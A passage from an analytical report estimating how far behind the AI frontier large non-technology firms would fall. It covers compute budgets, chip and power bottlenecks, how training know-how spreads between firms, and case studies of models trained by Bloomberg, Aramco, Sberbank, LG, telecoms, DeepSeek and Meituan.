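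At a tenth of that, the share in the first row of the earlier table, computing for a parity programme would cost about $2 billion in its first year. At a hundredth, it would cost $200 million, roughly what Z.ai spent, and leave the firm about two years behind. The next table compares the $2 billion with one large budget from each of five industries. The budgets are rounded from the companies' 2024 results, so they show only the scale. The last column shows how long the programme's annual cost would take to match the whole budget if that cost grew 3.5-fold a year and the budget stayed the same.

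| Company | Budget | Approximate size | Share taken by $2 billion | Time until the programme takes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco (oil) | Capital spending | $50 billion | 4% | 2.6 years |
| Walmart (retail) | Capital spending | $24 billion | 8% | 2.0 years |
| Volkswagen (cars) | Research and development | $23 billion | 9% | 1.9 years |
| Merck & Co. (drugs) | Research and development | $18 billion | 11% | 1.8 years |
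| JPMorgan Chase (banking) | Technology | $17 billion | 12% | 1.7 years |

All five could pay for the first year, and a $200 million programme would be a very small expense for them. None could keep up the larger programme for three years at that rate of growth. A large company's wealth determines whether it can start, but has surprisingly little effect on how long it can continue. Aramco's budget is about three times JPMorgan's, but would last less than a year longer. Even at the older growth rate of 2.4-fold, the budgets would last only between 2.4 and 3.7 years.

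The leaders have also become rich by the standards of these industries. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* reports that only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more cash than Anthropic at the end of June 2026. Every carmaker, drug maker, retailer and oil company had less.

Companies can borrow to cover these costs. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips without buying them. A company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. The chip supplier Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charge 5.75% on most of the guaranteed part and 8.5% on the unguaranteed part, which also ranks behind the guaranteed part for repayment. An established oil company might not need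 a guarantor, because it has a longer record of steady income than Anthropic.

A company that doesn't sell its model will find the debt harder to repay. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on the computing that served its customers. It can put much of the difference into the next model. A bank that trained a model for its own staff would have to fund it from lending fees or from savings that other departments also want to spend. Its managers would have to justify the programme again every year, at three or four times the previous year's cost.

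### Chips, memory and power

A newcomer with the money could probably find enough computing power for a first attempt. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A tenth of OpenAI's fleet would have been about 1% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then in operation.

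Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) suggests that demand for models to process text is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to process it grows three- to fourfold. Even Anthropic ran short and had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

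Anthropic normally books its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and most of its large contracts are hard to exit. The wait itself puts a follower further behind. Suppose a retailer orders capacity worth a tenth of what the leaders spend today and receives it after 18 months. If the leaders' spending grows 3.5-fold a year, it will by then be about 6.5 times as high, and the retailer's order will equal only a sixty-fifth of it. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the retailer would lag by about 19 months instead of ten.

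Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies two bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025: high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Chip factories therefore can't easily end the shortage by making more processors. By 2026 memory accounted for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% at the start of 2024. A carmaker would compete for that memory with Google and Nvidia, which place far larger orders.

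Building a data centre takes even longer. A one-gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years, according to Epoch AI's dashboard, and typically costs $38 billion up front. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier, so a tenth of its 2025 capacity would have cost about $7 billion to build. Land is easier to get than a large power connection, permits and equipment. Anthropic's partners spread 1.43 gigawatts over five sites partly because different companies already had these three. An oil company used to building power plants and negotiating with regulators might be better at this than most software firms, though it would still have to wait for chips.

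The same shortages may eventually slow the leaders. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples, a combined share of 20% would grow to about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow no faster than the total. Annual spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion in 2026, and Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require this spending to more than double every year. It considers such an increase feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy.

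If the leaders' spending stopped growing, it would at first help followers less than one might expect. In the last row of the lag table, a firm with a hundredth of the leaders' budget is 3.3 years behind, because the leaders were spending as much three years ago as they are now. But its lag would stop growing, and every increase in its budget would permanently close part of the gap. That would be a much better time than now for a patient large company to start.

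### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives everyone the same amount of computing per dollar, but Google designs its own chips and pays less for them than an outside customer would, and large buyers get capacity earlier. The formula also includes no delay between having the money and having the model, such as time for hiring a team or for failed runs. It leaves out data too, which a company might be unable to get at any price. All three simplifications make the lag look shorter than it would be for a newcomer.

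Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, shortens the lag, and Z.ai may be an example of how much. The $216 million it spent was about 4% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, which gives a lag of about 1.4 years in the basic version of the formula. Yet on cybersecurity its GLM-5.3 was only six to seven months behind the best closed models. The comparison is loose, since the spending dates from well before that model and cybersecurity is a single skill, but it suggests that an experienced AI developer can follow the frontier more closely than the formula implies.

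Know-how is the omission that matters most for a firm from another industry. The formula gives every firm the latest algorithms, but developers have stopped publishing many of them. OpenAI described the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019 and almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. If a firm learns of each improvement $d$ years late, and algorithms improve by a factor $a$ a year, the lag becomes

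$$L = \frac{\ln(1/f) + d\ln a}{\ln(gh)}$$

With the original numbers, a firm that hears of everything a year late falls almost six months further behind. On a tenth of the leaders' budget, it would then be about a year and a half behind, and it would need nearly 30% of their budget to cut the lag back to 12 months.

Money can't fully replace the missing knowledge, because rediscovering it takes large experiments. A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the biggest past algorithmic advances took a lot of computing power to develop and test. Pilz and colleagues observed in 2023 that such advances were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies.

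## How the know-how of model training reaches other firms

Few companies keep a new method to themselves for long. Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for a study published in 1985 and found that rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally learned the details of how a new product or process worked within about a year. By the earlier cost formula, learning of better algorithms a year late adds almost six months to a follower's lag. The lag may be longer for a bank, because the rivals in Mansfield's survey were already in the same business as the company that developed the method.

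### How industrial secrets get out

A rival that knows how a product works still needs time to build its own version. In the study of 48 products described earlier, by Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, imitation took about 70% of the innovator's time. Suppose an AI developer needs a year from first experiments to release, and a follower starts work when the details leak a year after the release. At that ratio, the follower needs about eight more months and finishes 20 months behind, well outside the 12 months allowed for parity. Rival developers usually do better because they are already running similar experiments when the details reach them, but a retailer would have no such work under way.

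Patents did little to slow imitators. Mansfield reports that, by the firms' own estimates, a patent raised the cost of imitating a product by a median of 11%. The increase was about 30% in drugs but only about 7% in electronics and machinery. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the innovator would have had to publish what it was keeping secret. Secrecy suits model training well, because customers see a model's answers but not the developer's choice of data, training settings or failed experiments.

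Adams and colleagues also measured how long knowledge took to spread between companies. The most common lag was 3.3 years when one company's scientific papers cited another's, and 4.8 years for patents. When companies cited their own papers, the most common lag was 1.8 years, about a year and a half shorter than for another firm's papers. Research in a given field took twice as long to reach the slowest industry as the fastest, and it spread faster where firms did a lot of research themselves. The lags for papers include months of journal review. AI researchers now often post papers online as soon as they finish them, so these lags are probably too long for AI. The faster spread to research-intensive industries is more likely to hold for AI, which would favour a drug maker over a retailer.

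Firms sometimes share know-how deliberately. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) reports interviews with managers at 11 American minimills, which make steel from scrap. Ten of the firms traded know-how with other mills, sometimes with direct competitors, and some even trained a competitor's workers free of charge. But they offered valuable know-how only to firms that could provide valuable know-how in return.

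He explains this with a simple model. Let $R$ be the profit a firm earns from a piece of know-how that its trading partner also has, and $\Delta R$ the extra profit it earns if the partner does not have it. Two firms that start with one piece each and swap end up with $2R$ each. If both keep quiet, each has $R + \Delta R$. Swapping therefore pays when

$$2R > R + \Delta R, \quad \text{or} \quad R > \Delta R$$

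Aerospace engineers said they normally exchanged know-how freely but stopped when a competition for an important government contract was near, because exclusive knowledge was then more valuable. Frontier developers compete like this nearly all the time, so they have good reason to guard their best methods. A bank doesn't compete with them, so telling it a secret would do them little direct harm. But the bank has nothing to offer in return, and if it learned to train its own models, it would buy fewer of theirs.

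Von Hippel also suggests that the quick leaks in Mansfield's survey may have been trades. If so, Mansfield's figures measure how fast know-how spreads among firms that can trade it, and a carmaker with none to trade would have to wait longer.

### Knowing how and being able to

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argue that a firm needs related knowledge of its own to recognise which outside discoveries are valuable and to use them. They call this ability absorptive capacity, and firms build much of it as a by-product of doing their own research. Prior knowledge helps individuals too. Students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. Mansfield, in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, found that Japanese firms tended to develop new products and processes faster and more cheaply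 than American firms, but apparently only when the innovation was based on outside technology. So firms with similar access to outside technology can differ in how well they use it.

Part of the missing knowledge is tacit, meaning that people acquire it by doing the work and can't fully write it down. For example, Hugging Face, which hosts and publishes open models, reported in 2025 that it had to restart the training of its SmolLM3 model after about a trillion tokens, because a bug had given the same random starting numbers to parts of the network on different chips. The team noticed the problem because the model was doing worse than a smaller one they had trained before. A firm training its first model would have had no earlier model to compare it with.

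Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a firm can simply buy absorptive capacity by hiring people or acquiring a company, because newcomers need time to learn the firm's needs and routines. Their doubt applies to knowledge that the firm has to combine with its other activities. A laboratory building general-purpose models needs little from the rest of a bank except money, so the bank could in principle hire a complete team and let it work independently. That would be faster, but it would be close to using the bank's money to found an AI company.

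They also describe "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, because it no longer recognises which developments matter and because starting later costs more. In AI, the higher cost of starting later applies fully to firms seeking parity with the frontier, but much less to firms reproducing an existing capability, since the cost of training a model to any fixed level keeps falling.

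### Technical reports and open-weight models

Anyone can read a technical report, so this channel is in principle as open to a bank as to an AI laboratory. But developers now disclose less in these reports. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores developers on how much they make public, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. It lists training data and training compute, which an imitator would particularly want to know about, among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. Of the six companies scored every year since 2023, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place to fifth and sixth, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

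The 18-point fall probably exaggerates the change, because the 2025 edition added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. That edition also covers matters that an imitator can ignore, such as a model's effects on society.

Some developers still publish a good deal about how they train their models. In 2025 DeepSeek described how it had trained its R1 model to reason by rewarding correct answers, and other teams soon repeated the method on a small scale. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, goes further and releases the training data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models. A drug maker could learn to pre-train a modest model from this material, but it would learn much less about what the leading developers did last year.

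Open-weight models also reach every industry, usually within months of the best closed models. In 2024 Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months on its general capabilities index. In October 2026 it reported a lag of six to seven months, but only for cybersecurity, so the three figures do not form a trend. The two later figures are shorter than the one-year lag in Mansfield's survey, which suggests that AI developers learn from each other, or make the same discoveries independently, at least as fast as manufacturers did.

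However, an open-weight model gives a firm the trained network but not the method used to train it. The firm can see how many layers the network has, but not which data the developer discarded or which experiments failed. A retailer that fine-tunes such a model learns almost nothing about pre-training, but it gains experience in post-training, testing and running models on many chips, which would help if it later tried to train its own model.

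### People who change employer

Employees who change jobs take with them know-how that published reports leave out. They mostly join other AI developers or found new ones, as former OpenAI employees did when they started Anthropic in 2021. These moves are easier in California, where many of these companies are based, because the state does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

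The pay offered to the most experienced people shows how scarce they are. After its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025, Meta tried to hire researchers from its rivals. In June of that year OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior positions came with such sums. Also in June, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired Scale's chief executive to lead Meta's AI work. By early September 2026 Meta ranked above Google on the Intelligence Index. A rich firm can apparently buy a great deal of know-how in little more than a year, although Meta had already run a large AI laboratory since 2013.

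A bank or oil company could pay for a few such people. Ten signing bonuses of $100 million would come to $1 billion, half the first-year computing cost of the parity programme described earlier. Banks have some experience of paying traders far more than their managers, but a retailer would have to disrupt its whole pay scale. The researchers would also want to know how much computing power they would have and for how many years, and an AI developer can usually make them a better offer on both.

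Counts of AI staff by industry overstate how close non-technology firms are to the frontier. In 2024 JPMorgan Chase reported more than 2,000 AI and machine-learning experts and data scientists, about seven times the 284 contributors listed for GPT-4, but this clearly did not make the bank seven times as able as OpenAI to train such a model. A data scientist who detects card fraud has useful skills, but has probably never had to fix a failing training run on 10,000 chips. People get that experience at the firms that carry out such runs, nearly all of which are technology firms. The know-how they take with them therefore mainly reaches rival developers and start-ups, much as biologists' know-how reached start-ups before it reached the established drug companies.

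### Learning from a stronger model's outputs

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, passes on skill without anyone changing employer. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 compares two ways of improving the same open-weight model, which had 32 billion weights. Reinforcement learning alone brought it to 47% on problems from a mathematics competition, while training on R1's outputs brought it to 73%. For a model of this size, distillation worked much better than repeating R1's own training method, and it needed less computing.

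Distillation gives a developer a student model that reasons well, but the developer does not learn how to produce the next improvement.

Leading developers also forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done so. A bank that did the same would take a larger legal risk than a start-up, because it buys from these developers and answers to regulators. It can avoid that risk by distilling from an open-weight model whose licence allows it, as R1's does, but such a model is some months behind the leading ones. Any firm with a competent fine-tuning team can use distillation, though AI developers gain the most from it because they can combine it with their own large training runs.

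### Hired suppliers

Suppliers can make money by bringing training know-how to other industries. Cloud companies rent out chips already configured for training, data firms hire specialists to write and grade examples, and companies such as Mosaic, which Databricks bought in 2023, help clients train their own models. A carmaker can put together most of a basic training programme from these services.

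A carmaker is unlikely to get the leaders' latest methods from a data supplier. After Meta bought its stake in Scale AI, one such supplier, OpenAI wound down its work with Scale, and Google reportedly planned to do the same. A data supplier learns which skills a developer is trying to improve, and neither company wanted Meta to find out. Developers this careful will not knowingly let a supplier resell their best methods to a carmaker. Suppliers can widely sell only standard practice, which may be a year or two old.

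The client may also learn very little if the supplier's engineers choose the data, run the training and fix the failures. The carmaker then has a model trained from scratch but still can't train the next one itself.

### Money against knowledge

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of computing power from that of better methods. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. If $y_i$ is the score of model $i$, as a fraction and corrected for guessing, and $c_i$ its training compute, their equation is

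$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 at a score of 50% and about 2.2 at 90%. The term $\delta_t$ stands for methods that the whole field shared at the time, $\nu_j$ for the developer's advantage, and $\varepsilon_i$ for everything specific to the model. The estimate of $\beta$ is 0.79, so ten times as much computing adds 0.79 to the log-odds.

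The table shows what changed between the best models at the start and end of the period, and between the first model to pass 15% and the smallest model from a major developer that later passed it. Figures are rounded log-odds.

| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 | +0.7 |
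| The developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiarities of the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The first column is the best evidence that money is the tighter limit. GPT-4.5 used roughly 5,000 times as much computing as Llama 2 70B, and that difference alone accounts for more than the whole improvement. OpenAI's own methods added little. A firm with excellent methods but a small budget would not have come close to matching GPT-4.5.

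There is also a good case that lack of knowledge holds other firms back. In the second column, better methods let a developer reach the same score with a fiftieth of the computing. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their computing as small developers did. Even among a single developer's models, efficiency differed 41-fold between the 10th and 90th percentiles, so a newcomer can't count on its first run being a good one. Their main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which rely more on post-training and therefore on skilled staff. When they added ten such models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. The large companies compared earlier could all pay for a first year at a tenth of the leaders' budget, so lack of money can't be what keeps them from starting.

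The compute figures for the large closed models are outside estimates, though leaving those models out did not change the overall pattern. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by shrinking a larger model and training the smaller one on the larger one's outputs. Minitron's compute figure omits the computing used to train the larger model, so some of what looks like know-how in the second column is really that earlier computing.

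The estimates can be put into the earlier lag formula. If a firm needs $k$ times as much computing as the leaders to get the same result, the lag becomes

$$L = \frac{\ln(1/f) + \ln k}{\ln(gh)}$$

For OpenAI, the developer effect is 0.805, so relative to a small developer $k = 10^{0.805/0.789}$, or about 10. A firm with a small developer's know-how would then be about a year behind even with OpenAI's budget, and so would a firm with OpenAI's know-how and a tenth of its budget. Lack of money is the larger handicap for firms that spend less than a tenth of what the leaders spend, and lack of know-how is the larger one for firms that spend more. At $2 billion a year, each sets the firm back about a year, or two years in total. At $200 million, lack of money sets it back two years and lack of know-how one.

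The value of $k$ is very uncertain. The range within one standard error is 1.4 to about 80, which corresponds to a delay of between two months and almost two years. A first-time developer probably belongs in the upper part of that range, because many models in the data are adaptations of another developer's base model and so already contain that developer's pre-training know-how.

The knowledge gap should shrink for a team that trains a model every year, because it learns from its mistakes and can hire people who have seen how others do it, but a fixed budget falls further behind every year. A lack of knowledge is therefore probably the main obstacle to a large non-technology company's first competent model, while money is more likely to keep it from reaching parity. If such a company closed a one-year knowledge gap in its first two or three years but kept its budget fixed, it would fall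 about as far behind again for lack of money.

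## Companies outside the technology sector that have trained large models

At least five companies outside the technology sector have trained a large general-purpose model from scratch: Bloomberg, Sberbank, LG, China Telecom and SK Telecom. Saudi Aramco may be a sixth. None of them has demonstrably reached parity, although LG and SK Telecom report test results that would qualify. DeepSeek and Meituan, which are borderline cases of non-technology companies, very probably did.

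"Large" means trained with at least $10^{23}$ FLOP, about a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. This threshold is now low. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, confirmed 81 models above it, and a year later there were at least 324, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Models built on someone else's weights do not qualify. This excludes Foxconn's FoxBrain and the Thomson Reuters model, even though the Thomson Reuters model took about $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP according to *Thomson* (2026).

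### Bloomberg's model for finance

Bloomberg earns most of its money from terminals that deliver financial data and news. It counts as a non-technology company because customers pay mainly for the information, though anyone who sees the terminal as software could disagree. In March 2023 it described BloombergGPT, a model with 50.6 billion parameters that a team of nine had trained from scratch on 512 Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon.

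Bloomberg wrote little of the text used to train its language model, although that text was supposed to be its advantage. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the company's archives of financial documents supplied 363 billion tokens, of which 298 billion came from web pages Bloomberg had collected. Its own journalism and analysis supplied only 5 billion, or 0.7% of the full training set. The team added 345 billion tokens of public text, but the total was still below the roughly 1.1 trillion recommended for their budget by a published rule for balancing model size against quantity of text. They stopped training after 569 billion tokens, when the model no longer improved on text held back from training.

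The rule of thumb for training compute gives

$$6 \times (50.6 \times 10^{9}) \times (569 \times 10^{9}) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

Wu and colleagues report that training Bloomberg's model took $2.36 \times 10^{23}$ operations. To save memory, their chips discarded intermediate results and recalculated them later. This raised the operations per weight and token from six to about eight, which explains nearly all of the difference between the reported total and an estimate based on six. The run took 53 days, or 0.65 million chip-hours, and *FinGPT* (2023) estimates that it cost $2.67 million. Bloomberg had budgeted twice as many chip-hours, partly to allow for failures and restarts.

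Bloomberg tested BloombergGPT on five public and twelve internal financial tasks, along with 42 general ones, and compared it with GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM, three open models of the time. Bloomberg reported that it clearly beat them on the financial tasks and was competitive on the general ones. But on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, it scored about 39%, against 44% for GPT-3. Bloomberg had therefore come close to matching GPT-3, a model from June 2020, nearly three years later.

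OpenAI released GPT-4, trained with roughly a hundred times as much compute as BloombergGPT, two weeks before Bloomberg's paper appeared. Later in 2023, researchers at Queen's University in Canada and JPMorgan Chase tested GPT-4 on several of the same public financial tasks. On a series of linked questions about company reports, GPT-4 got 76% right, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT was still better at picking out the names of people and companies, but GPT-4, with no special financial training, did better on most of the tasks BloombergGPT was built for.

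Bloomberg never used BloombergGPT in its products. *The Third Path for Domain Models*, a blog post on company-built models, quotes the head of Bloomberg's terminal products as saying that the model is "not used at all in any of our products". The terminal now uses commercial models, open-weight models and small models that Bloomberg makes itself.

### What Saudi Aramco built

Saudi Aramco announced Metabrain in March 2024, calling it the first large language model for industry. Company engineers were to use it for tasks such as predicting drilling speeds. Metabrain is the only model from a non-technology company among the 33 that Epoch AI estimates took at least $10^{25}$ FLOP to train. At $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, it would have used about half as much compute as GPT-4, which came out a year earlier.

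Epoch AI marks the estimate as low-precision. It appears to be the usual multiplication:

$$6 \times (250 \times 10^{9}) \times (7 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.05 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

The figure of 7 trillion training tokens for Aramco's Metabrain is doubtful. Middle East AI News' *World's largest industrial LLM revealed!* reports 7 trillion tokens of public and internal data, but AGBI's *Aramco launches world's first industrial AI model* (2024) reports 7 trillion "data points" from the company's 90-year history. Those could be sensor readings from wells and refineries. An oil company can hardly have written trillions of tokens of text, since Bloomberg, a news publisher, could find only 5 billion tokens of its own. If the figure does mean tokens, most of them must have been public text.

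Aramco's hardware is another reason to doubt that it did a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, which would take about 11 million chip-hours at the efficiency assumed earlier. Aramco says it owns several Nvidia SuperPODs, ready-made clusters that typically had up to about 1,000 chips each in the H100 generation. A cluster of that size would have needed about 15 months for the run. Aramco announced that its latest SuperPOD was going live in September 2024, half a year after the launch. It may have rented other chips, but it has not described a run on that scale.

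The model then seemed to shrink. In June 2024 Fortune reported that engineers expected to start using a trillion-weight version later that year. In February 2025 an Aramco executive said that the Metabrain in service had 70 billion weights and that the trillion-weight version was still in development, according to Oil Review Middle East's *How Aramco is driving AI on an industrial scale*. The larger model may not have failed, since a smaller one is cheaper to run. But Meta's widely adapted Llama models also have 70 billion weights, so Aramco might have adapted one of them. JPT, a petroleum engineers' magazine, reports that Aramco's American subsidiary paid for a separate energy model, which a software company fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 in sizes up to 70 billion weights.

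This evidence doesn't prove that Aramco adapted someone else's model. The executive said that the company develops "our own models with our own data", which could describe either training from scratch or adapting an existing model. Metabrain can't count as a confirmed reproduction without test scores or a technical report, and its place on the list is not evidence of how capable it was.

The list ends in mid-2025. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models had passed the threshold, and many more have surely passed it since. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028. Passing the threshold also means less than it once did. xAI's Grok-3 had used about $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP by February 2025, so a new model at the threshold would use about 2% of that compute.

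### Sberbank, LG and the telephone companies

Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, is the clearest case of a bank that learned to train large models. It has presented itself as a technology company since 2020, but it still earns most of its revenue from banking. It released GPT-3-style Russian models in 2020 and the chatbot GigaChat in April 2023. In November 2025 it released GigaChat 3 Ultra, which has 702 billion weights and, according to SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, was trained from scratch on 14 trillion tokens.

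GigaChat 3 Ultra is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The compute formula therefore uses the 36 billion weights active for each token, not all 702 billion, and gives about $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. These figures are very close to those of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 with 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Sberbank also adopted some of the design techniques DeepSeek had published. If the two models are about equally good, Sberbank was 11 months behind DeepSeek. DeepSeek-V3 was itself roughly at the level OpenAI had reached with GPT-4o in May 2024, which would put Sberbank about a year and a half behind OpenAI.

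LG, which makes appliances, televisions, chemicals and batteries, set up a central AI institute in December 2020 and presented the first version of its EXAONE model, with 300 billion weights, a year later. EXAONE 4.0, from July 2025, has only 32 billion weights, but LG trained it on 14 trillion tokens, using about $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. LG reports a score of about 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best models of July 2024 had scored about 59%, so on this test LG was well within the 12-month lag allowed for parity.

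The comparison favours LG because it relies on science, mathematics and coding tests. Scores on these tests rose sharply from late 2024, when developers learned to train models to reason at length. For a while, any competent developer that copied DeepSeek's published R1 method could beat the previous year's best model on them. A model with 32 billion weights usually knows fewer facts and handles long, unfamiliar tasks less well than a much larger one. LG may have reached parity in mid-2025, but its own results on a few favourable tests don't establish that.

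Telephone companies form the largest group. China Telecom released TeleChat2-115B in September 2024. Training its 115 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would have taken about $6.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, more than Sberbank or LG used. South Korea's SK Telecom, which had published small language models by 2020, released A.X K1 in January 2026. The model has 519 billion weights, 33 billion of them active, and took about $2.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. SK Telecom claims mathematics and coding results close to those of a DeepSeek model about five months older, which would also put it within 12 months of the leaders, but the objection to LG's scores also applies here. KT in South Korea and NTT in Japan have trained smaller models from scratch and would probably raise the number of reproductions if their compute were known.

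These companies count as non-tech because they sell network connections rather than software, but their business is closely related to the industry they entered. They already ran data centres and employed many engineers. This fits the pattern in older technologies, where new entrants tended to have related knowledge.

States backed most of these efforts. The Russian state owns half of Sberbank plus one share, and China Telecom is state-owned. South Korea selected LG and SK Telecom to compete in a programme that offers chips and data for building national models from scratch. In January 2026 the programme enforced the from-scratch condition by dropping Naver, the country's largest internet company, after finding that it had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei et al., 2025) lists Aramco among the companies that finance national models.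 Governments want models in their own language, on their own soil and out of reach of sanctions, and will pay to build one where a business would rather rent. Bloomberg is the only one of the five without a state connection, and it gave up after one model. An American retailer or a European carmaker is more like Bloomberg than Sberbank in this respect.

### Announcements from carmakers, energy companies and retailers

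Companies have made many other announcements, but few qualify as further cases. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto introduced MindGPT for its in-car assistant in 2023 and says it developed the underlying model itself. Tesla trains its own driving software, but this is not a general-purpose model. Xiaomi trains general-purpose models and now sells cars, but it started as a maker of phones and other electronics.

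State-owned energy companies have mostly worked with technology suppliers. China National Petroleum Corporation built its Kunlun model with Huawei, iFlytek and China Mobile. The model reached 300 billion weights in 2025. Abu Dhabi's ADNOC developed a system with 70 billion weights with the AI company G42 and Microsoft. The supplier may have done the difficult part of these projects. The announcements rarely make clear who chose the data, ran the training or supplied the starting weights. Walmart was similarly vague in 2024 about Wallaby, a family of models for retail. Drug makers have trained models of proteins and molecules, which are valuable to them but not general-purpose.

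Any list of these companies has gaps. A bank could train a model for its traders without disclosing it, and companies seldom announce failed training runs. The count of successes is therefore a minimum, and dividing it by the number of known attempts would overstate the success rate.

### DeepSeek, Meituan and Ant Group

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used machine learning to trade shares. The fund had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by 2021, and its co-founder Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek as a separate company in 2023. DeepSeek-V3 appeared about a year and a half later. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) puts its training compute at about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a tenth of GPT-4's, though it was closer to a seventh by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The same study cites an Artificial Analysis score for V3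 within about ten points of GPT-4o's. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on DeepSeek's own tests, a few months after OpenAI first showed o1. Even if those tests somewhat favored R1, DeepSeek had reached parity by then.

The case for crediting DeepSeek to a non-technology firm is that High-Flyer, an investment manager, had hired the researchers and assembled the chips before DeepSeek existed, rather than buying a finished laboratory. This is the best evidence that a financial company can learn to train leading models, but High-Flyer's trading already depended on machine learning, so it had much less to learn than a lender or an insurer would.

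The LongCat team at Meituan, a delivery company, started in 2023 and released its first model in the second half of 2025. In June 2026 it released LongCat-2.0, which Meituan says it trained from scratch on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to The Standard. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*.

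To estimate the compute, one also needs the number of active weights. The earlier LongCat-Flash used 27 billion of its 560 billion weights for each token, according to *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026). At the same proportion LongCat-2.0 would use about 77 billion, and training would have taken

$$6 \times (77 \times 10^{9}) \times (35 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.6 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

The total would fall below $10^{25}$ only if fewer than about 48 billion weights (3%) were active. LongCat-2.0 therefore probably belongs on an updated version of Epoch AI's list, and the evidence for it is better than the evidence for Metabrain.

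Meituan claims that the model matches or beats leading closed models on some coding and agent tests. Its reported score of 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering problems, is higher than those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but lower than those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Users seem slightly less impressed. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports a general view that the model comes close to Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so this informal judgement implies a lag of about five months. Meituan would still be at parity if the true lag were twice as long.

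Ant Group is a borderline case because its payment service, Alipay, also runs on an internet platform. Its Ling-1T model, from October 2025, has a trillion weights, about 50 billion of them active. It was trained on at least 20 trillion tokens, using about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Ant compares it favourably with leading models, but the company's own tests are not enough to show whether it was within 12 months of the best.

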